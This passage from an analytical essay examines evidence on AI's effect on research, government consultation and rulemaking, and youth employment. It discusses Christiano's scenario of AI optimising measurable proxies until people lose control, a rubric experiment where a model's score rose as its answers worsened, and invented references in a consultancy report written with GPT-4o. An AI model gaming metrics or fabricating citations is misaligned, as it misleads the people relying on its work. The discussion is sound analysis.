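Counting themes can also give campaigns too much weight. If 10,000 people send in the same paragraph, the count rises by 10,000, but officials learn only one new argument and the fact that many people care about it. AI makes it easy to reword each copy, so the copies are harder to recognise. In a study by the innovation charity Nesta, more than three-quarters of participants were still worried about people manipulating the model after hearing how the developers planned to prevent it.

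Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025) found that most of its 144 participants liked Consult overall, 67 per cent thought it would benefit consultations, and 85 per cent wanted human oversight. Nesta also advised the government to measure whether Consult affects how many people respond and who they are. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that when one area let people opt out of AI summaries of their comments on a local plan, around 5 per cent did so, and officials read those responses themselves. Nobody knows how many people didn't respond because they expected a machine to read what they wrote.

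Some people have suggested using AI to write comments on behalf of groups that might not otherwise take part. *DOCKET* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce the views of the groups that comment on US rules. The models agreed most with government and industry. Telling OpenAI's models to answer as a member of another group shifted their agreement by only a few points, perhaps because most comments on rules use the formal language of officials and companies. A government that relied on AI-written comments would mostly get the views of groups that are already well represented.

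Consult can add some understanding as well as speed, because it uses every response to find themes, whereas officials often use a sample. The Scottish officials also said it left them more time to think about what the responses meant. But the evaluations didn't test whether this led to better policy. The government says Consult sped up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, but that doesn't show whether abolishing it was wise.

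### Drafting regulations in the United States

A US federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, explain its reasons, invite comments and answer the important ones before the rule becomes final. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to write its rules with Google's Gemini model. At a demonstration in December, a presenter told staff that Gemini could draft a proposed rule in minutes. Gregory Zerzan, the department's top lawyer, wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He told staff that the rules didn't have to be perfect or even very good, only "good enough", according to Undark (2026).

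AutoConnectedCar's *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026) notes that the draft in the demonstration lacked some legally required text. *Wildly irresponsible*, another article based on ProPublica's report, says the US Department of Transportation had already used Gemini for an aviation rule that it had not yet published. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals, so a mistake could kill people.

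The introductory text in these documents sets out the agency's evidence and reasons, and a court can strike down a rule if they are inadequate. The presenter reportedly dismissed most of this text as "word salad" that Gemini could easily produce. Suppose the department wants to let pipeline companies inspect their pipes every ten years instead of every five. Gemini could write several convincing pages defending the change before anyone had checked how quickly the pipes corrode. When officials wrote the text themselves, they had to think through at least some of the evidence and reasons.

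Faster drafting may also save less time than it seems, because writing is only one stage of making a rule, just as transcription is only one part of a historian's work. The department could save more time by cutting analysis and consultation, but then it might not learn that the rule is a bad idea.

### Finding rules to repeal and tracking their effects

In July 2025 The Washington Post reported on another AI tool, from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created to cut spending. The tool looks for regulations that the law doesn't require. The plan was to review about 200,000 federal rules and repeal half of them by January 2026. The housing department had already used it to make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations in under two weeks, but an employee there said it had misread the law in several places. By November 2025, the head of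 the government's personnel office was saying DOGE no longer existed as a central organisation.

A lawyer can check whether a law requires a particular rule, but that doesn't settle whether the government should keep it. Suppose a rule makes landlords fit smoke alarms in public housing, and no law requires that rule. The tool could correctly list it as optional, and repealing it could still lead to deaths. To decide whether to repeal it, an official would need to know how many fires the alarms had caught early.

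In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a new office to build a system that links the country's laws to court rulings, official procedures and public services. The system would track how laws affect people and the economy, and suggest changes. The government expected it to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 per cent.

Tracking the effects of laws matters more here than speed. Few governments do this systematically, so even a simple record would be useful. But to tell whether a law caused a later fall in unemployment, the AI system would need a good comparison, as economists do when they study the minimum wage. If it suggests changes to hundreds of laws at once, the effect of each change will also be harder to identify.

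### Assistants for civil servants

Governments have also given officials general AI assistants, and most trials have measured how much time the assistants save. About 20,000 UK civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot in late 2024 and reported that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, which the government describes as about two weeks a year. But the officials estimated the savings themselves, and programmers have greatly overestimated how much time AI saves them. The UK government reports that an earlier assistant, Redbox, had 5,330 users at its peak. It has since stopped developing Redbox because commercial products now do similar work.

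The Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at its own Copilot trial and published the results in 2025. It found no strong evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive. It also compared the work of a small number of people with and without Copilot. Those using Copilot wrote summaries faster and better. They also made slides faster, but the slides were worse, and they analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. These results are now old, and current models are much better with spreadsheets.

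This trial came closest to measuring quality, but it assessed documents rather than the decisions based on them. A minister can still make a bad decision after reading an excellent summary if the summary covers the wrong options or leaves out the people who would lose most.

Before adopting a policy, officials often estimate how much it will cost and how many people will use it, and both estimates can be checked a few years later. A department could randomly give some teams an AI assistant and compare the accuracy of their estimates with that of teams without one. This would take longer than a survey about time saved, and it wouldn't show whether the policies were fair, but it would show whether the assistant helped officials understand the likely effects of their decisions. Academic projects that automate policy evaluation could use the same kind of test.

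### Invented references in official reports

In 2025 the Australian government published a report that it had paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to write. The report reviewed a computer system that penalises people on unemployment benefits if they miss appointments or fail to look for work. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte supplied a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o model, and agreed to refund part of the fee.

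The employment department said the corrections didn't affect the report's findings or recommendations. This is only partly reassuring, because if an adviser can remove the evidence for a claim without changing the claim, the claim may not have been based on that evidence. Rudge pointed out that the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim hadn't come from any particular source.

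A department could use software to check that every reference in a report exists before paying for it. Someone would still have to read the cited papers and decide whether they support the report's recommendations.

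## How much AI speeds up research in each field

Many comparisons of how much AI speeds up research in different fields use papers and citations, because every field produces them and they are easy to count. Others use records of which tasks scientists give to AI, or surveys of what scientists expect. The results differ on which fields gain most, and those based on papers can put the social sciences ahead of mathematics.

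### Papers and citations

*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. After researchers started using a language model, they posted about 36 per cent more papers in an archive that mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science. The gain was about 53 per cent in a biology archive and 60 per cent in SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. If checkable answers determined how much a field's output rises, the physics, mathematics and computer science archive should have gained the most and SSRN the least.

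Kusumegi and colleagues detected AI use from the wording of abstracts. They had a language model rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, identified the words it used more often, and looked for those words in later abstracts. This method misses a mathematician who finds a proof with AI but writes the paper herself, and it counts an economist who uses AI only to polish his English. The gains were largest, between 43 and 89 per cent depending on the archive, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom write in a second language. This suggests that much of the effect comes from help with writing, which every field needs.

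Detection errors can also make AI users look more productive than they are. If a detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of human-written abstracts, someone with two papers has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one false flag, and someone with ten papers has about a 40 per cent chance. The group counted as AI users will therefore include too many prolific researchers. Kusumegi and colleagues followed the same researchers over time, which removes much of this problem. But they can't rule out that people took up AI just as they were about to publish more anyway.

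*Can GenAI Improve Academic Performance?* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025) compared social and behavioural scientists who seemed to use AI, again judging by the text, with similar researchers who didn't. The apparent users' output rose by about 15 per cent in 2023 and 36 per cent in 2024, relative to the others. The 2024 figure is well below the 60 per cent that Kusumegi and colleagues found in SSRN, and about the same as their figure for physics, mathematics and computer science. The social sciences' apparent lead may therefore depend on how a study identifies AI users and counts papers.

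Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, measured a different kind of AI use. They trained a language model to tell from a paper's title and abstract whether the research itself used AI, for example to classify images of cells. They applied it to 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, going back to 1980, so most of the AI they found is older than ChatGPT. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

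These ratios are much larger than the others, but they compare scientists who use AI with those who don't, and the users may already have had more money, larger teams or more ambition. Citations also partly reflect fashion, since a method that thousands of people are trying will be cited even if it turns out to add little. The study left out the social sciences and humanities, so it can't show whether AI helps the natural sciences more.

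### Which fields and tasks scientists use Claude for

Usage records show how scientists use AI without the need to detect it in finished papers. The largest set is in Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (5 November 2026), which covers 207,049 research sessions from August and September. Of these, 128,914 were in the general Claude assistant and 78,135 in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists and built an economic model of how much AI could speed up research.

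To protect unpublished work, Anthropic had a language model label each session and kept only the labels. In one step the model judged whether the session was scientific research, and in another it assigned the session a field, subfield and task from a database called SciNet. The economist Lukas Althoff, one of the report's lead authors, created SciNet with a colleague. It catalogues research tasks in the way that O*NET, the US labour department's database, catalogues what people do in each job. The version that Anthropic used lists 7,262 tasks in 34 fields, according to a summary on a Korean programming forum, Park's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). Althoff explains in *SciNet* that language models wrote the task descriptions.

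The labels are often wrong. Anthropic tested the classifier on 5,000 artificial transcripts written to match known labels, and it got the field right for 83 per cent, the subfield for 74 per cent and the task for 69 per cent. Accuracy on tasks fell to 64 per cent when the test left out transcripts that contained the label's own wording. When Anthropic kept only the roughly 60 per cent of sessions with the highest classifier confidence, the main correlations changed by no more than 0.04.

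That is reassuring about the overall pattern but less so about small fields. If computer science accounts for a third of coding sessions and the classifier labels 1 per cent of those computer science sessions as history, these mistakes alone would raise history's measured share from a true 0.5 per cent to more than 0.8 per cent. The classifier could make the same mistake every time, even with high confidence.

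Fields with more researchers had more sessions. The number of researchers explains about 62 per cent of the variation between fields in the use of Claude, but only 38 per cent for Claude Code (both on a logarithmic scale). Computer science has 4.3 per cent of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7 per cent of Claude Code sessions, and machine learning has 1.2 per cent of researchers but accounted for 15.2 per cent of Claude Code sessions.

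The formal sciences and the social sciences as a group were both overrepresented in use of the general assistant. Chemistry and medicine were underrepresented, which fits the idea that physical work limits the use of AI. But the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that use was also relatively low in the arts, the humanities and some social sciences, where few people work at a laboratory bench. Humanities scholars and social scientists other than economists also made little use of Claude Code.

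Charles Yang's February count of scientists on GitHub ranked the fields differently from Anthropic's data. Mathematicians had one of the lowest rates of Claude Code use, at about 1.4 per cent, and economists and social scientists had the highest, though Yang found adoption surprisingly uniform across fields. The two sources aren't directly comparable, because Yang counted people and Anthropic counted sessions, so a few heavy users could raise a field's share in its count. Mathematicians may also have no reason to put proofs on GitHub.

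The differences between tasks are easier to interpret because they appear within fields as well as between them. The table shows four of the eight categories. The time estimates come from SciNet and leave out work such as teaching and reviewing.

| Task | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
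| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The scientists in the survey ranked ideas and hypotheses as the most important work for their results, and data gathering second. They used Claude least for the work they ranked highest. Data gathering often needs someone in a laboratory or clinic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports several possible reasons for the low share of sessions classified as work on ideas. Scientists may discuss ideas in sessions that the classifier labels as something else, prefer to think of their own, or find AI weak at generating them.

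*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists, found that AI shaped which ideas people considered. Scientists exploring a new direction often asked ChatGPT what to investigate. Once they had a question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked for criticism or improvements. But reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages.

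OpenAI and Anthropic each studied their own customers. OpenAI's sample came from a special plan for academics in seven fields, none of them in the social sciences or humanities. Anthropic's came from personal subscriptions, so it leaves out people whose university or employer pays. It also excludes Claude Code runs started by another program, which probably leaves out some of the most automated research. Counting sessions is also a poor way to measure benefit, since fixing a comma and cleaning a year's data can each count as one session.

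### Suitability for reinforcement learning

SciNet also includes a rating of how well each task suits reinforcement learning, so researchers can test the claim about checkable answers on thousands of tasks instead of a few fields. Anthropic used this rating to help distinguish the tasks AI does well from those it does badly, and also had a language model score how much of each task AI could do in theory. Tasks in the top fifth of this score made up about twice as large a share of Claude sessions as of researchers' time, and four times as large a share of Claude Code sessions. Scientists hardly used AI for tasks in the bottom fifth.

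The pattern of use is evidence that scientists give AI the work it suits, but it is weaker evidence that the work suits AI because its answers can be checked. Language models produced most of the ratings, and their training data includes many articles arguing that AI learns best where answers can be checked. This may lead a model to rate checkable tasks as both easier to train on and easier for AI to do, in which case the two ratings would agree even if the argument were false. Experts could find out whether this happened by testing AI on a random sample of the tasks and comparing its performance with the ratings.

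Also, most tasks in the bottom fifth are physical. If a language model can't pipette a liquid, we can't learn from its low use for pipetting whether a verifier would help. The informative comparison is between two tasks that people do entirely at a desk, such as debugging a statistical program and choosing a theoretical framework.

### The bottleneck formula

A historian who no longer has to transcribe by hand still has to do the rest of her project, and the same limit applies in every field. If AI instantly does 38 hours of a researcher's 100-hour study, the remaining 62 hours allow her to finish $100/62 \approx 1.6$ studies in the time one used to take. In general, if a share $s$ of the work becomes instant, her output rises by at most

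$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

The limit rises slowly at first and then very quickly as more of the work is automated. Automating half of the work can at most double output, while automating 90 per cent can multiply it by up to 10 and 95 per cent by up to 20. Time spent checking the AI's work reduces the gain. In the example, if the researcher needs ten hours for checking, a study takes 72 hours and the gain falls to about 1.4 times. This is a realistic concern, because the scientists in OpenAI's study asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed more expertise.

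Anthropic's report estimates that current AI, if scientists made full use of it, could take over between 27 and 52 per cent of the researcher hours in a new study, with a median of 38 per cent, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026). SciNet estimates that researchers spend 63.4 per cent of their time on teaching, reviewing and other work outside their own studies. Saving 38 per cent of the remaining 36.6 per cent would free about 14 per cent of the week, or roughly 0.7 of a working day. The Chinese outlet's headline of a three-day week instead applies the 38 per cent to all five working days, which gives a saving of almost two days.

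### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic's economic model converts such estimates into gains in scientific output. With current AI and widespread adoption, output would be 2.02 times as high in statistics, 1.96 times in computer science and 1.41 times in chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic estimates AI could multiply scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026). If halving the work doubles output, AI would have to remove about half of the work in statistics and 29 per cent in chemistry to produce these gains. Both shares are within the range of hours that Anthropic thinks AI could take over.

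In a much more ambitious scenario, AI can do all non-physical work. Output then rises 15- to 16-fold in mathematics, statistics and computer science, and reportedly also in economics and many of the humanities. It rises three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40 per cent of their time on physical work.

The laboratory figure is higher than the maximum given by the bottleneck formula. If 40 per cent of the hours remain, a researcher can do at most $1/0.4 = 2.5$ times as many studies. However, Anthropic's model holds the research budget constant rather than one person's hours, and the limit can be higher when the remaining work is lower paid. Suppose a study needs 60 hours of desk work at $50 an hour and 40 hours of bench work by a technician at $30, for a total of $4,200. If AI makes the desk work free, the study costs $1,200, and the same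 budget pays for 3.5 times as many studies, provided that the laboratory can hire more technicians. A difference in pay is only one possible reason for the higher figure.

Radar Digital notes that the simulations don't fully account for equipment and materials. If each study in the same example also uses $1,000 worth of chemicals, automation lowers its cost from $5,200 to $2,200, and the gain drops from 3.5 times to 2.4 times. In fields that use particle accelerators or large clinical trials, the gain could drop much further.

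The scenario's main assumption for the humanities is that AI can do the non-physical work at all. Philosophy involves almost no physical work, so the scenario must predict an enormous gain for it, whether or not anyone knows how to train an AI to choose between moral premises. This can't be evidence that philosophy will speed up as much as mathematics, because the scenario assumes away the difference between them. It also doesn't account for the quality of the ideas, so sixteen mediocre papers could count as much as sixteen good ones.

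Anthropic presents these results as scenarios, not forecasts. They are still a company's assumptions about its own product, and nobody has observed a gain of this size in any field. Such estimates can drop sharply, as an earlier one from Anthropic did. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the company first calculated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. The estimate fell to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after Anthropic allowed for tasks at which Claude fails, and to between 0.6 and 0.8 after it also allowed for tasks that AI can't speed up.

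Current models fail less often, and many scientists expect AI to do much more in future. About 40 per cent of the 528 respondents to Anthropic's survey thought that AI would carry out entire research projects on its own by 2030, and 64 per cent by 2035, while 16 per cent thought it never would. In OpenAI's survey, 98 per cent expected AI to raise the rate of discovery in their field, mostly by completing tasks faster. But Anthropic's respondents were mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences, and scientists who have signed up for a free or special AI plan are unlikely to be sceptics. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, their opinions also can't show which fields will gain most.

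### The cases side by side

The strongest measurements from individual fields use different units, so the last column of the table doesn't rank the fields. It shows what people have managed to measure, which also varies by field.

| Field or use | What can check the work | Time to a verdict | Physical work | Measured effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proof checker; expert readers | Minutes to hours by computer; days to years by people | None | Best systems solved 2 of 10 research problems in February 2026 and 9 of 10 in October |
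| Software | Tests; later, users | Minutes for tests; months for use | None | 2.8 times as many commits, 1.3 times as many releases |
| Protein science | Laboratory measurement | Weeks to years | A great deal | 16–25% more papers on proteins without a measured structure, relative to others |
| Materials science | Making and measuring the material | Days to identify it; years to show it is useful | A great deal | 36 intended compounds in 17 days, but no reliable measure of faster discovery |
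| Economics and political science | Rerunning code; experiments | Hours for code; years or never for causes | Little, apart from fieldwork | Agent users reported 75% more working papers, but AI may not be the cause |
| History | The original document | Minutes for a transcription; no fixed time for an interpretation | Some, in archives and scanning | Accurate transcription of many documents at a cent a page |
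| Ethics and philosophy | Logic for inferences; other people's judgement for premises | No fixed time | None | Models come close to human raters when judging critiques |
| Government consultations | People who reread the responses | Seconds per response | None | Estimated saving of 50–70% of cost and time |

Only the rows on software, protein science, economics and consultations give anything like a measure of speedup, and those on economics and consultations depend on weak comparisons or a department's own estimate. The mathematics row shows the largest and best-tested gain in AI's ability in the table, but it doesn't show how much faster mathematicians as a whole are learning new things.

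No study has measured a change in the pace of research in history or philosophy. AI may have had little effect, or few people may have looked for one. Historians often publish their main work as books, which take years to write and which studies of preprints largely miss.

### Checkability or physical work

Both explanations predict that mathematics and software will benefit from AI, so to tell them apart we can compare philosophy, which lacks a verifier, with laboratory science, which needs physical work.

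The evidence suggests that what AI can do in a field depends more on how easily answers can be checked than on how much physical work the research requires. Mathematics and philosophy both require little physical work, yet AI has gone from solving a few research problems in mathematics to solving most of them, and has produced no comparable results in philosophy. Protein science requires a lot of physical work, but AI has nearly matched experimental accuracy on a problem that people had failed to solve for decades. AI's poor results on RNA, for which there is less data, suggest that abundant data also helped.

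Where scientists use AI is better explained by how much physical work is involved than by how easily the results can be checked. They use it less in chemistry and medicine than in the social sciences, and less for gathering data than for analysing it. Writing is the clearest evidence against the checkability explanation. No program can tell whether a paper's introduction is good, but writing's share of Claude sessions is twice its share of research time. Scientists can benefit without such a program because they can read and fix a draft in a few minutes. Neither explanation accounts for why scientists use Claude much less for ideas and hypotheses than for writing, since ideas and hypotheses need no physical work and are about as hard to check.

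The two obstacles can be put into one formula. Let $p$ be the share of a study that is physical, and suppose AI does the rest. Let $k$ be the time people spend checking and correcting AI's work, as a fraction of the time they used to spend doing it. Output then rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{p + (1-p)k}$$

Suppose that checking takes a tenth of the original time in mathematics and chemistry but half of it in philosophy. Mathematics, which involves no physical work, becomes 10 times as fast. Chemistry, with 40 per cent physical work, becomes about 2.2 times as fast, and philosophy twice as fast. These values of $k$ are invented, but the example shows that two fields can have almost the same gain for different reasons. Chemists would benefit from robots that do the physical work, while philosophers would need a judge they could trust to do the checking.

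The relative importance of the obstacles also changes as AI improves. Suppose $k$, which measures how much human effort it takes to trust a result, is one-half in chemistry. AI then speeds up research by a factor of only about 1.4. Better checking can raise this to 2.5, where physical work prevents further gains. Philosophy has no such limit, so reliable AI could eventually speed it up more than any laboratory science. Anthropic's most ambitious scenario describes roughly this situation. Whether it ever happens depends on $k$, which is hardest to lower in fields where nobody agrees on what a correct result looks like.

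Kusumegi and colleagues' paper counts don't fit either explanation. Biologists, who do a lot of physical work, increased their output more than physicists and mathematicians did, and social scientists increased theirs most. AI's help with writing probably explains much of this, so the counts are poor evidence of how much AI speeds up the rest of the research.

### More papers without more progress

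Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that producing papers faster could even hold science back. The number of papers has grown exponentially for decades, while several attempts to measure progress have found it steady or slowing. They call this the production–progress paradox. If writing papers isn't what limits progress, writing them faster won't speed it up.

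They attribute the bottleneck partly to the time it takes a community to absorb new ideas and discard bad ones. If the number of papers rises by 60 per cent while the number of reviewers and their hours stay the same, each paper gets about 37 per cent less attention. Reviewers also can't rely on polished writing as a sign of careful work any more, because AI can make careless papers look just as polished. Kusumegi and colleagues found that sophisticated writing used to go with a better chance of publication, but that this relationship reversed in papers written with AI.

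Errors can spread in the same way. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more than twice as often as women* cites research showing that the rate of invented references in biomedical papers rose more than twelvefold from 2023, and some of these papers influence clinical guidelines. Social scientists are less hopeful about their field than about their own output, and the article reports Anthropic's guess that they may fear an overloaded review system and more cautious, incremental research.

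Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will help scientists get better predictions out of theories they should abandon. For centuries, astronomers who believed that the planets circle the Earth improved their forecasts by adding circles to the model. A neural network would have improved those forecasts further and given astronomers even less reason to question the theory. A verifier that checked only the predicted positions would have rewarded the better forecasts even though the theory was wrong.

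Hao and colleagues found some evidence that AI narrows research. They used a language model to map papers by topic and found that papers that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent smaller range than other papers. Scientists who used AI also engaged 22 per cent less with one another's work. Hao and colleagues' explanation is that AI draws people towards subjects that already have plenty of data. The narrowing is small, though, and it may be a good thing if scientists are leaving topics that lead nowhere. The study also provides little evidence about language models, which can work with far less data about a topic than the older methods needed.

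Matthew Schwartz's work with Claude shows that the number of manuscripts can be a poor measure of progress. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*, he reports 36 manuscripts across 18 fields in three months, including a model of how forest trees live and die. An ecologist told him that one finding would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped him turn it into a better model, an improvement that the manuscript count would not reflect.

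The paradox doesn't prove that more papers slow science down, because earlier scientists may have made the easier discoveries. If each new discovery now takes more work, progress would have been even slower with fewer papers. AI can also help researchers read and check the papers they have. The same kind of agent that produces journal submissions can rerun the code behind thousands of published papers and flag mistakes, and it can translate or summarise work that a reader would otherwise skip. These uses help most where a computer can check a paper's claims. In fields where reviewers have to weigh an interpretation, extra papers arrive just as fast, but reviewing them still takes a person's time.

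## Does understanding of social consequences fall behind?

If people still have to review social research by hand, a new technology could spread through a society before anyone knows what it does to those affected. The argument that AI makes this dangerous has four premises:

1. AI quickly increases technical power.
2. Decision-relevant understanding grows more slowly.
3. Lack of understanding is what holds back good decisions.
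4. The resulting lag causes serious harm.

The argument depends on all four. The first has the most support, although measured gains in finished work are much smaller than gains in what AI can do. Researchers have tested the others far less.

### Where the argument comes from

The American sociologist William Ogburn named the problem "cultural lag" in his book *Social Change* (1922). He argued that machines change first and the laws and customs that ought to fit them change later, so people suffer in between. One of his examples was industrial accidents. American factories mechanised rapidly from about 1870, but most states passed no laws to compensate injured workers until after 1910.

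Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked on the risks of advanced AI, had a similar worry and recommended differential intellectual progress, which means "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". For AI, they wanted work on safety, including its philosophical problems, to outpace work on making systems more capable.

Brian Tomasik, whose main concern is reducing suffering, extended this beyond AI in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). His rough guess is that faster technology does harm on balance, with many exceptions, and that social science generally does good. He imagines people in the Middle Ages developing technology so fast that they are about to build general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but he thinks they would have made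 worse decisions than a society that took several more centuries to get there. Tomasik therefore asks how wise people are when they reach a given level of power, not just whether economic growth makes them wiser. His answer assumes that wisdom depends a good deal on time, which the thought experiment can't prove.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning helps most with goals that someone can measure soon, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score well. For example, a campaign can use trial and error to find messages that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to find out whether electing her would help create the society he wants.

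A police force might use AI to reduce reported burglaries. The system might find that a longer online reporting form lowers the figure more than extra patrols do, even though the burglaries continue. Officials who notice could switch to a survey of victims, a better measure, but the system would then look for ways to improve the survey results. Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while and then become too complicated for people to manage. By that point, institutions would have plenty of data but still base their decisions on the wrong measures.

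Something similar happened on a small scale in the rubric experiments, where a model's score kept rising as its answers got worse overall. But judges could still see that they were worse. Christiano's scenario requires a society in which nobody can tell, or in which those who can tell can't change course.

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman doubted that such a drift could last. If people had AI that mostly did what they wanted, he argued, they would immediately use it to build better AI and undo the manipulation. If they could no longer do that, they would soon lose nearly all control over the future. Christiano himself wrote that in his median outcome, people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

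### Whether AI is costing young people jobs

The second premise is too broad to test all at once, but governments want to know whether AI is taking jobs from people at the start of their careers, and economists have worked hard on that narrower question. Opinions have changed quickly. In 2025 the journalist Derek Thompson wrote in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* that a new Stanford paper had him thinking about changing his mind again.

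The latest version of that paper, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, uses monthly payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers they started with, the exposed occupations had 89 left, but would have had 110 if they had kept pace. The gap is therefore

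$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

or 19 per cent. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways, and the result depends on which differences they adjust for. The table compares employment growth among young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth. It uses data from firms with records going back to 2018. The ranges are approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

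| Adjusted for | Difference in growth (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| Both, and sensitivity to interest rates | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for degrees halves the estimate, but it isn't clear that economists should do it, because the payroll data fit two explanations. If the pandemic damaged students' education, employers may have had a reason unrelated to AI to hire fewer graduates, and the adjustment rightly removes that effect. But if AI replaces the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a job, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

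The timing is ambiguous too. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The end of a boom could explain the first 13 points of the fall, but not the other 17.

The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. It was 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, which could be due to chance, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The payroll sample contains more large firms and more AI-exposed jobs than the economy as a whole.

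### The remote-work explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work explains the decline in junior hiring better than AI does. New employees need supervision and learn from the people around them. Both are harder at a distance, so a firm whose staff work from home has a reason to prefer experienced people.

They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI are mostly ones that people can do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two. A study that measures only AI exposure can therefore pick up the effect of remote work. If both exposures are measured on the same scale, the apparent effect of AI is roughly

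$$b_{\text{AI}} = \beta_{\text{AI}} + 0.77\,\beta_{\text{remote}}$$

where the two $\beta$s are the real effects. If remote work cut the junior share of new hires by 5 percentage points and AI did nothing, AI would still seem to cut it by almost 4.

When Lambert and Schindler tested exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, a difference of two standard deviations in either one predicted a fall of 4 to 5 points by 2025. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They don't rule out large effects of AI on employment, and their results stop in 2025, before the most capable agents appeared.

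Brynjolfsson and colleagues then copied this method as closely as they could with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in young people's share of new hires. So the disagreement seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and job advertisements and identified junior staff by their positions and work histories, whereas the payroll study used age.

Other evidence supports the remote-work explanation. Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out that youth unemployment began to rise before AI spread widely. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm to those in occupations exposed to AI. But researchers at the St. Louis Fed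 linked about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds*. In this case, employers are asking more of young applicants instead of replacing them with AI.

Remote work and AI may also have combined to reduce junior hiring. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, but suggests that remote work turned routine office jobs into digital tasks that AI could later take over. If so, adjusting for remote work hides some of AI's effect, and the decline cannot be fully divided between the two causes.

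In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for a sudden rise in unemployment in June, July and August 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, but it still showed no significant increase.

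This result and the 19 per cent gap can both be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a warehouse job lowers employment in an exposed occupation without becoming unemployed. A household survey may also miss a moderate change in such a small group, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same survey too noisy to compare young workers by occupation.

### What would settle the dispute

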